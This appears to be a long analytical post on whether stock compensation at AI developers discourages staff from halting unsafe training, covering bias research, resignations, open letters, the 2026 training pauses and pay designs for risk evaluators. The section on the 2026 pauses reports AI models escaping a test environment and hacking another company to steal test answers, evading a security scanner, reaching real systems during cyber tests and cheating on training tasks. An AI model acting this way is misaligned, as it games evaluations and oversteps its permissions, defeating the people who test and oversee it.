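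A company that only counts objections would see the same drop, from 30 to 15, whether stock made researchers afraid to speak up or biased their beliefs about the danger. Suppose the company then convinces its staff that speaking up won't hurt them. Objections would return to 30 if fear had kept researchers quiet, but would stay at 15 if the stock had biased their beliefs, because the missing researchers had looked at the result and decided it was harmless. Even if everyone who still saw a danger in that case spoke up, the company would only get back to 30.

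A confidential survey has the same limitation. It can reveal the concerns of an employee who is afraid to voice them, but an employee with a biased belief will sincerely report that he has none.

Penalties also work badly. Moore and colleagues point out that severe punishments can deter auditors only if the auditors know when they are being unfair. An auditor who believes the accounts are acceptable does not feel threatened. He also knows his client personally and will face the client's annoyance next week, while the investors he might harm are strangers and any prosecution is unlikely and years away. An AI researcher likewise knows his manager personally, while the people his work might harm are strangers.

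Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help either. According to Martin's summary of their 2002 article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that people cannot control their biases even when they try. They thought that disclosing a conflict might make auditors more biased, and that investors would not know how much to adjust for it. They also thought stricter standards were unlikely to solve the problem, because even a little ambiguity allows bias.

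A second opinion is useful when the second person's errors are independent of the first's. At an AI developer, the second person usually works for the same company and owns the same stock, so even agreement among ten colleagues that a result is nothing to worry about would be less reassuring than it sounds. A researcher who sells his stock after making up his mind about a model may still keep the opinion he formed while he owned it. Moore and colleagues think that once people have taken in information from one side's point of view, they find it hard to go back and see it impartially.

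Biased belief may be detectable, since the agents in the experiments admitted to some bias. But they could not correct it themselves, even when they were paid to be accurate.

### Chief executives' options and product recalls

The closest evidence on physical safety, rather than accounts or house prices, comes from research on chief executives. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives of public companies between 2004 and 2011. The companies, all regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, made food, drinks and medical devices. The researchers measured how much of each executive's pay came from stock options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product in the following year.

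*Throwing Caution to the Wind*, the NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the study, says the researchers counted only the two more serious classes of recall. Companies that gave their chief executives more stock options had more recalls. *Strategic CSR - Stock options*, a 2016 blog post, quotes an estimate that raising options from 25% to 75% of a chief executive's pay increases the probability of a later recall by 35%. If that is a relative increase, a 10% chance of a recall would rise to 13.5%.

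The researchers argue that options reward success without punishing failure, so an executive who holds a lot of them prefers speed to thoroughness, and mistakes slip through in design, production or distribution. An earlier study by Sanders and Hambrick found that chief executives paid largely in options were more likely to produce big losses than big gains.

The result is harder to interpret because a recall is itself a kind of halt. A company with more recalls may have made more dangerous products, or it may have been more willing to withdraw them. An executive with a lot of options would presumably be less willing to withdraw a product, so the true effect on safety could be larger than the recalls suggest. Companies in a risky phase may also both recall more products and pay more in options.

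The link was weaker among long-serving chief executives and nearly absent among founders who still ran their companies. Gilroy quotes Adam Wowak's suggestion that founders may care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers still run by their founders, although protecting a company is not the same as protecting the public.

Much of the stock at AI developers would not have the effect described in the study. The average option at Anthropic behaves almost like a share, so its owner loses money when the price falls. Wowak thought restricted stock might give executives a more balanced view of risk for the same reason, but the study did not test this. The worry applies better to recent hires, whose options have high exercise prices, but they rarely decide whether to release a model, and the study was about people who make that sort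 of decision.

### From accounting fraud to an AI halt

Exposing a fraud usually lowers a company's share price far more than halting a training run would. False accounts inflate the price, so much of the loss after exposure is permanent. A short halt might hardly move the price. The same shareholding therefore gives an employee much less reason to keep quiet about a training run than about a fraud.

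AI employees own so much stock that even a small fall in its price may be enough to keep them quiet. An ordinary employee with a $50,000 spread on his options would lose that amount if he exposed a fraud at his company and the options became worthless. A researcher with $10 million in stock would lose $100,000 if a halt lowered the price by only 1%. The researcher can more easily afford the loss and is more likely to recover it, but it is twice the amount that may have kept the other employee quiet.

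Reporting fraud also differs legally from halting an AI training run. Someone who finds a fraud can point to the rule it breaks and a regulator who enforces it, and he may get into legal trouble himself if he helps to cover it up. Training an AI model is normally lawful, so a researcher who wants to halt a run has to interrupt colleagues who have done nothing wrong, and he runs no comparable legal risk by letting them continue. But he is not accusing anybody of a crime, and he can begin by asking for another test. The allegations that Call and colleagues counted were much more drastic than such a request, so even if stock options did suppress them, employees with options might still have raised smaller doubts with a manager.

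The research on biased belief probably applies better to AI employees. Readers of the scenario that Scheetz and colleagues used knew that the expenses were in the wrong column, whereas signs that a model is concealing its abilities can have several explanations, some of which would let work continue. Moore and colleagues gave auditors cases in which the rules were unclear. Even with no real money at stake, imagining a different employer was enough to change how often the auditors approved the accounts. A laboratory experiment with a $3 bonus can't show how much further $10 million in stock would move a real employee's judgement.

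## What AI employees with equity have done so far

AI employees, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic, have already faced a few of these choices with their own stock at stake. Some cases suggest that equity discourages dissent, but in others employees spoke out or stopped work even though they stood to lose money.

### The staff who brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff were waiting for a tender offer that would value the company at about $86 billion, and investors were unlikely to pay that much for a company in chaos. Within days, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to fire Altman, also signed. Altman returned within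 five days, and the share sale later went ahead.

The outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, and people with a financial interest in the company overruled them. This seems to weaken the hope that a disinterested decision-maker could halt work at an AI developer.

But the letter is weak evidence about stock. The directors never said they had fired Altman to stop something dangerous, so the staff were not choosing between their money and anybody's safety. Many were presumably loyal to him, or angry that the board had explained so little. Refusing to sign must also have been awkward once most of their colleagues had. Microsoft had offered to match their pay, which made the threat to leave less risky. Employees who owned no stock might have signed for the same reasons. The letter does show how quickly staff can act together when they think their company is about to collapse, and a halt that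 seemed to threaten the company could meet the same reaction.

### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company or disclose information, or else lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). The ban on criticism had no end date and applied even to criticism based on public facts. Employees who signed could not mention the agreement.

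Departing staff had 60 days to sign. Their equity was in profit participation units, which are rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits, and they could sell these only at sales the company organised. OpenAI could exclude former employees from those sales, so even someone who kept the units had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

These terms deterred criticism far more than ordinary stock ownership does. Suppose a former employee has $2 million of vested equity and his criticism lowers the company's value by 1%. Normally he would lose $20,000. Under the exit terms he could lose the whole $2 million, a hundred times as much, even if nobody paid attention to what he said.

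Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing trust in its leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's exit terms, although doing so put his equity at risk. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, which by his account was at least 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised after the terms became public and promised not to enforce them, but Kokotajlo did not know this would happen when he refused.

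So at least one person cared more about being free to speak than about most of what he owned. It is much harder to tell how many people made the opposite choice, partly because anyone who did feel silenced had promised not to say so. Some of those who signed may have had no criticism to make, and some may not have noticed the requirement in the paperwork they signed when they joined.

Kokotajlo was also protecting his freedom to talk about OpenAI after leaving, and his refusal did not stop any work there. A few weeks after the terms became public, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn about serious risks from AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

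### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and employees must stay for six before any equity vests, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The company was preparing to list its shares at the time. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

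He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and he criticised both companies. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused them of racing towards AI that improves itself, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His OpenAI equity would have lost value too if the posts had frightened investors, but any influence it had on him was not enough to keep him quiet.

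Coxon's OpenAI equity may have made leaving easier, though. He had also spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, so he had probably saved a good deal and could expect to find another job. Neither the size of his OpenAI holding nor the value of the Anthropic stock he gave up is public. He may have given up a much smaller share of his wealth than Kokotajlo did.

Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and had presumably waited until their stock vested. If they did wait for that, equity delayed their objections but didn't prevent them. A year's delay matters a lot in AI and would be almost impossible to detect, because someone who stays for the money and then leaves over safety looks the same as someone who became worried later.

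Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners in future. He therefore had no particular training run to halt, and objected to the whole enterprise. In his posts he also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Huamani reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, which they could do without giving up any stock.

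### The letter about pacing AI

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed a milder statement, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees of several AI developers published it on 28 July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,134 signers that day, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signers and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

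Some of the signers, including Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, had enormous holdings, but signing put very little of that money at risk. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, told her they did not want a pause.

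A slowdown that applied to every company would also remove shareholders' main reason to fear a halt, which is losing ground to rivals, so even an employee who cared only about the share price could have signed.

The companies whose share price depends most on AI had the most signatures, though we might expect them to have the fewest if stock held people back. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz quotes the results.

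| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

This doesn't mean that stock made people braver. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and its staff could see their chief executive's name on the list. The LinkedIn totals also include many employees whose work is unrelated to training models. A cautious reading is that the effect of equity, if any, was too small to outweigh those differences when the letter hardly threatened anyone's equity.

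About 3% of OpenAI's staff signed to ask for a way to slow down, compared with over 90% who signed in 2023 to save the company and its chief executive. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the company had grown more than tenfold in between and Trask counted the later signatures on the evening of the launch.

Of the 1,134 people who signed the letter on the first day, 267, or nearly a quarter, did so anonymously, even though their own executives had signed it. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online. One signer, known on social media as Roon, says he gave his real name and the organisers thought his pseudonym would be cooler. But some of the others were probably afraid of consequences at work, and an employee who was afraid to sign this letter openly would find it far harder to stop a training run.

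The signers' comments suggest that many of them felt trapped by competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company was willing to stop on its own. His colleague Geoff Penington was apparently still looking for big improvements in training, although he used to wish they were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

### The training pauses of 2026

Work stopped at both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It says it did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pause development at that level, and that the company had never before paused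 any AI development over safety concerns.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. In a separate case, OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after incidents such as the model knowingly working around a security scanner.

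On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case. Anthropic then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed on hold until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

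Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. It had probably paused some training by then. Both could be true, since pausing some training environments is not the same as pausing a whole model, but people outside the company could not have known about the pause.

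The companies write "we" throughout, and neither they nor the reporters who covered the pauses mention any employee whose objection led to one. Altman explained OpenAI's pause in public, but it is unclear whether he proposed it or approved someone else's proposal. Some people in the industry credited the staff letter. Nolan quotes Roon, who wondered whether the pauses were a success story for *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter may have helped, but OpenAI says it paused some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident, which came before the letter.

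The executives approved these pauses while preparing to list their companies, when one might expect them to be especially careful of the valuation. But pausing was cheap, and doing nothing might have looked worse to investors after such public accidents. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.002% of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company, or $176 for an employee with $10 million of its stock. The pause itself will have cost more, since OpenAI mentions great cost and delays to its research, but it gives no total.

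Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told her that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not case-by-case decisions.

Anthropic had also stopped work earlier in the year, before any public accident. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These decisions are better evidence that an AI developer will give up some speed for safety without public scrutiny, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act, since a model that cheats is a worse product.

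Even so, some flawed environments ended up in training, and Anthropic admits that they stayed there longer because its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. This is roughly what biased belief would look like, but tired people also do this when warnings arrive faster than they can check them. Anthropic says it was building environments faster than it could vet them.

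### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

In February 2026, the same month as the discarded training, Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have forced a much longer halt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting of the policy and gives his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

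Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not meet the commitment in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would cross the next thresholds, which concerned weapons of mass destruction and AI that can do AI research. Anthropic would then have had to protect its models against government-backed hackers.

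He also thought that pausing alone would do little good. Some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity, and he expected a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince anyone else that they were dangerous. A company that halted under those conditions would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic had already been in that position since May 2025, when it tightened its protections because it could no longer rule out that a model would help people make weapons. Nine months later, after an expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

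Karnofsky says that the strict commitment put pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would hurt the company badly and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that protections were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest now that a bad finding no longer triggers such a heavy penalty.

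This is a rare first-hand account of how the prospect of an expensive halt affects the people who judge whether to call one. A risk evaluator with $10 million of stock would have had a personal reason to feel that pressure. But Karnofsky thought a long pause by Anthropic alone would be bad for the world as well as the company, and someone who agreed could have felt the same pressure without owning any stock. His belief that the calls were reasonable is also hard to check, since the experiments with auditors and agents suggest that people notice only a little of their own bias.

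One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people discussed the change at such length without mentioning the money. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder, so his family's wealth depends heavily on the company. He wants the outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports to have no equity in it, which suggests that he takes such conflicts of interest seriously. Other commenters regarded the change as a broken promise, saying employees had told them the old policy was binding.

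Anthropic weakened the commitment as its valuation rose. The company was worth about $4 billion when it published the first version in 2023 and $380 billion when it removed the commitment, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In the same years, however, its competitors got stronger, which Anthropic's chief science officer emphasises, and the prospect of strict regulation faded, which Karnofsky emphasises. Either change could have led people with no stock to the same decision.

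OpenAI's experience with Astra is at least weak evidence against Karnofsky's worry. OpenAI's framework also required a pause after an unwelcome finding, and the company announced the finding anyway. But a denial would have been embarrassing, because several outside experts had already suggested that OpenAI's models might have crossed the "Critical" line. The resulting delay also lasted only weeks, and an evaluator whose finding would stop the company for years would be under much more pressure.

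### Taking a personal risk and stopping work

People have objected at great personal cost, and companies have stopped work. Those have been separate events.

| | Personal cost | Management's support | Work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Small unless they had to leave | Largely, against the board | No |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | Risked about $1.7 million | No | No |
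| Coxon's resignation | Lost stock of unknown value | No | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Very small | Yes | No |
| Training pauses | Small, and shared by all shareholders | Yes | Yes |

There is no public case of an AI employee halting work against the company's wishes while their own stock was at stake. The researcher in the earlier examples would have to do this, so there is no direct evidence of how he would behave.

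Money alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because resigning can cost an employee more than halting. In the earlier example, the researcher stood to lose about $300,000 on average by halting a run, including the risk of dismissal, while resigning would certainly cost him his $4 million of unvested stock. Someone prepared to resign over safety is therefore prepared to lose several times what a halt would cost on average.

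Coxon may lack the power to stop a training run. Anyone can resign without permission, but stopping a run takes either authority or the agreement of people who have it. He would also need a particular run to object to, and his complaint was about the race as a whole. The drawback of resigning in protest is that the company loses a worried person and the work continues.

Competition could also explain much of why employees seem to hold back from halting work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down but that no company can risk doing so alone. An employee who owns no stock could accept that argument and let a training run continue. Separating the effect of competition from that of stock would require comparing colleagues who see the same test results but own different amounts of stock,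 and nobody has published such a comparison.

### The employees nobody has heard from

Kokotajlo and Coxon became well known because they spoke publicly. An employee who saw the same things, thought about his unvested stock and said nothing would not appear in any news report. About 5,000 of the Anthropic employees in Trask's count had not signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of its launch. Some must have disagreed with it or not got round to signing, and others may have been worried about their careers or their shares, but we cannot tell from the count how many had each reason.

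Successful halts can be just as hard to see. Anthropic threw away three days of training in February, but outsiders learned about it only at the end of August, in a post about other incidents. Somebody presumably noticed the cheating and persuaded colleagues to discard the training, perhaps in an ordinary meeting and without risking anything. If AI developers are at all like the water utility where Havinga watched the repair crews, most stops are small and never reach the public. The famous cases would then make AI employees seem more heroic and less effective than they usually are.

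Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, and will let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. The investigators could ask whether anyone had wanted to stop those tests beforehand and what happened if they said so, and some of the answers may become public.

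## Changing what safety staff own

If stock makes people slower to halt work, an AI developer could stop giving it to the employees who judge whether its models are safe. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), a short post on a forum about AI risk, proposed this when employees' holdings were much smaller than they are now.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The post points out that nearly all staff at AI companies get a large part of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for warning of danger could lose a great deal of money by doing so. The company could avoid this conflict of interest by paying its risk evaluators in cash. The post argues that companies have to get basics like this right even if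 making advanced AI safe turns out to be easy.

Some readers objected that paying staff in cash would cost too much. One estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, and that paying 1,000 of them in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. At the same rate, paying 100 risk evaluators in cash would cost an extra $60 million a year. Stock grants may be much bigger now, but even an extra $2.5 million a year for each of the 100 would total about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

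Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock would be easier than keeping them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. An evaluator who took $1 million in stock in February would have had between $3 million and $4 million by November, allowing for the new shares the company issued, while one who took cash would still have had $1 million. The company could not have promised to make up the difference, because extra cash that depends on the share price would give evaluators the same financial interest as stock. It could offer more cash at the start, but some good evaluators would probably still move to teams that build the models and get stock.

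Paying evaluators in cash might also lower their standing with colleagues, which one supporter of the proposal called part of the strongest objection they knew of. Evaluators who own the same stock as everyone else lose money when they call for a halt, which shows that they mean it, and colleagues feel some loyalty to them. Evaluators paid differently might look like members of a rival camp. Someone replied that a company's response to a risk estimate should not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems, and that its risk management is broken if it does. The supporter agreed but did not expect companies to meet that standard, and still favoured cash.

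This objection is partly right, but owning stock makes an evaluator more convincing only if he speaks up, and he won't give a warning if owning it has already led him to believe the test results are harmless. People outside the company also find it harder to recognise his sacrifice, because many of them think warnings about extinction are good for an AI company's business, so they find an evaluator who owns no stock easier to trust.

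The company would also have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator. Executives usually make the final decision on a release and own the most stock, so paying only the testers in cash would leave the people who can overrule them with the same conflict of interest. If the company counted more people as evaluators, staff would find it harder to move between safety work and other jobs.

Even then, an evaluator would still have a salary and a career in the industry to protect, and friends at the company. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, agents on a flat fee favoured their own side about as much as agents with money at stake. One Anthropic employee guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity does. Before he worked at Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*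 that selling his wife's stock would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he would still be married to the company's president.

No AI developer has publicly adopted cash-only pay for its risk evaluators. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness", an executive responsible for reducing the harm its models do, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). Few jobs seem to fit the 2024 proposal better. Anthropic intends the trustees who can appoint most of its directors to have no financial stake, but they do not test its models.

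### One employee's decision to accept equity

Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the risks of advanced AI, had to decide what to do about equity in late 2025, when he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explained the move, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

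Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. Stock could bias his judgement, and what was best for a stockholder might also differ from what was best for the world. He did not want his decisions to increase the risk from AI for such reasons, and thought that refusing the equity would help a lot to prevent that. But he would not turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and perhaps having children.

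He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and sell it or give it up later if his role or the situation changed. He also planned to live so that he would still be comfortable if he quit or the stock lost its value, a sensible precaution he could take without anyone's permission. Putting off the decision is riskier, because the stock may be worth much more by then and will have had longer to influence his opinion about whether to keep it.

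Carlsmith distinguished between several options that people tend to confuse. A company could give equity to nobody, pay only its safety staff entirely in cash at the same total value as their colleagues' pay, or pay safety staff less than others. People could also informally pressure safety staff to give up their equity voluntarily. He worried that lower pay would drive away strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money, and who could earn more by making models more powerful. He was not sure which option would be best to promote.

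Giving nobody equity would remove two of the objections to cash pay, because executives would have no stock either and evaluators would be paid on the same terms as everyone else. At $600,000 per person, replacing the equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would cost about $3.2 billion a year, or nearly 5% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company could apparently afford that, but it would have to recruit against rivals whose offers might make people rich, and it could hardly take back the stock that staff already own.

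Another Anthropic employee with equity said in the same discussion that the stock hardly mattered. This employee could not remember ever thinking about the value of the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. When a reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them, the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim. The employee still felt sure of it, but the agents in the bargaining experiments were also confident, and they were wrong.

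### Stock bans for auditors and regulators

Some professions don't leave this decision to the individual. Under US rules, an accountant is not independent if the accounting firm, a "covered person" in it or that person's immediate family has any direct investment in a company the firm audits. The SEC (2021) counts bonds and options as well as shares. The SEC explains elsewhere that covered persons include the audit team and those above it in the chain of command, so the rule also applies to bosses who could overrule an auditor.

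The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, bans all its employees and their spouses and minor children from owning stock in any company that gets 10% or more of its sales from products the agency regulates, according to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*. But staff who don't have to report their finances may, under certain conditions, own less than $15,000 of such stock, and anyone may invest in a mutual fund that doesn't concentrate on these companies. An employee who used to work for a drug company can keep a pension from it, unless that would force them to withdraw from central parts of their FDA job.

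The FDA's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees 2023* (2023) warns applicants to the agency's drug centre that the ban covers many companies in industries from medical devices to tobacco. Even fluoride toothpaste and sunscreen count as drugs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear reactors, bars only some of its staff from owning shares or bonds in companies that run, build or design reactors, or in certain nuclear fuel companies. Its *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994) applies the ban to commissioners, senior executives and anyone else whose duties call for it, along with their spouses and minor children. Newly covered employees have 90 days to sell, and until they sell they must stay out of decisions that would affect the value of their holdings.

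An AI developer could define its risk evaluators the way the NRC (2026) lists these jobs, office by office. The NRC's list includes the inspectors stationed at reactors and the agency's lawyers but leaves out most staff in computing and human resources. The developer's list could start with the people who test models and continue up to whoever approves a release.

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these bans leads to better decisions. Such a study would be difficult because everyone in the same job is under the same ban, which leaves nobody to compare them with. In its directive, the NRC justifies its ban by the need for public confidence that it runs its programmes impartially, and a ban could provide that confidence without making inspectors more accurate.

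The experience of auditors suggests that banning share ownership is not enough. Arthur Andersen's auditors could not own shares in Enron, the client whose collapse brought down their firm, but the firm still depended on Enron's fees. Former Andersen staff also favoured their client in the earlier experiment, even though the client was imaginary. US regulators have still kept the ban. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied in June that the agency wanted to weaken its standards for auditor independence. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the SEC may revisit outdated parts of the rules but will not propose changes before 2027.

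The bans show that organisations can recruit skilled people who agree not to own certain stock, but regulators and auditors never receive that stock as pay. A nuclear inspector can invest his savings elsewhere at little cost, while an AI evaluator under the same rule would give up a large part of what his colleagues earn.

### Ways to keep stock but change the incentive

A developer unwilling to impose a ban could sell evaluators' stock for them as soon as it vests and put the money in a diversified fund. Evaluators would then have much less to lose if their employer's share price fell. If the sales were automatic, nobody could accuse them of selling because they had seen bad test results.

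This would not help with unvested stock or shares under a lock-up, and each year's new grant would rebuild his exposure. Tax is also a problem, since someone who sells $10 million of stock might have only about $6 million left to invest. When a US agency orders an employee to sell, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that postpones the tax on the gain, provided the money goes into government bonds or a diversified fund, according to the FDA. Staff at AI developers have no such certificate, so Congress would have to create one for them.

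In a blind trust, the evaluator hands his shares to a trustee, who may sell them and buy others without telling him, so that he no longer knows whether a high share price would make him richer. But he knows which shares he put in, and if a lock-up prevents the trustee from selling, he can guess that the trust still holds them. The NRC counts interests held through a trust as ownership, so its staff cannot keep reactor shares this way. A trust works better if the trustee has to sell the original shares by a fixed date, but then it is a slower way of diversifying.

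A longer holding period changes which events affect what evaluators earn from their stock. Suppose a company barred them from selling until five years after vesting. The price would probably have recovered from a two-week halt by then, so they would have less reason to fear one. If an unsafe release did harm that came to light three years later, they would still own the stock when the price fell.

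But a longer holding period keeps their exposure high. After enough years there, an evaluator who vests $2.5 million of stock a year would always have about $12.5 million that he could not sell. He would worry less about a short dip in the share price and more about anything that might let a rival get permanently ahead, which could include a long halt. The experiments on restricted stock also suggest that people who can't sell may keep quiet unless the reward for speaking up is large. And someone who expects AI to change the world completely within five years may not care much about what he can sell after that.

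A company could instead hold back part of an evaluator's pay for several years and cancel it if a model he had approved caused serious harm. He would then lose money after an accident even if the share price barely changed. In the earlier example, a halt cost the researcher $80,000 on average and lowered the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. To offset that loss, the company would have to hold back $40 million, four times as much as he owns. A smaller sum would do little to encourage a researcher who kept his stock to halt work.

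It could also backfire after an accident, because the people who knew most about what happened would have a reason to hide it or blame something else. One forum commenter suggested the reverse, paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude people without other income. A successful halt would also be very hard to reward, since it prevents the accident that would have proved the evaluator right.

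Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that the company owes an employee and pays years later, if it can still pay its debts. A promise of $10 million in ten years pays the same amount whether the share price doubles or halves. An evaluator paid this way gains nothing from a successful release but loses most or all of the money if an accident bankrupts the company, so he has less reason to take risks and more reason to prevent a disaster. However, he has no financial reason to prevent harm that the company would survive, and he would oppose a halt long enough to threaten its survival.

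### The $10 million example under two designs

The same halt would lower the share price by 1% and the chance of a company-destroying accident by 0.2 percentage points. In one alternative case, the researcher has sold his $10 million of stock and bought a diversified fund. In another, the company owes him the $10 million as a debt instead.

For the fund, assume that 2% of it is invested in his employer. Assume too that the accident would knock a fifth off the value of everything else in the fund. (These are invented figures, and they ignore tax.)

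| Average effect of the halt on him | $10 million in company stock | $10 million in a fund | $10 million owed by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower share price | –$100,000 | –$2,000 | $0 |
| Company more likely to survive | +$20,000 | +$400 | +$20,000 |
| Other companies less likely to suffer | $0 | +$3,920 | $0 |
| Total | –$80,000 | +$2,320 | +$20,000 |

The fund leaves him almost indifferent, because a gain of $2,320 means very little to someone with $10 million, so he can decide on other grounds. He would also lose some money if outsiders were harmed, because he now owns a small piece of the companies that would suffer. With the fund, he would gain from any halt that lowered the chance of the accident by more than about 0.09 percentage points. The threshold was 0.07 for society as a whole and 1 for a shareholder. His threshold is so close to society's partly because of the invented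 figures, but a diversified investor will generally be nearer to the public's position than someone who owns only one company.

The debt gives him a reason to halt, perhaps too strong a one. If the halt lowered the chance of the accident by only 0.05 percentage points, he would gain $5,000 on average, but society would lose $4.25 billion. An evaluator whose pay never benefits from a release could block models that are safe enough. In practice, his career and his colleagues would push him against halting, so a company might accept this bias in its evaluators to offset everyone else's.

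Neither design protects an evaluator's unvested pay if the company dismisses him for calling a halt. He cannot put unvested stock in a fund, and he might forfeit part of the debt when he leaves. The company would have to let evaluators keep their accrued pay even if it dismissed them, or pay them in cash that vests immediately.

### Giving the money to charity

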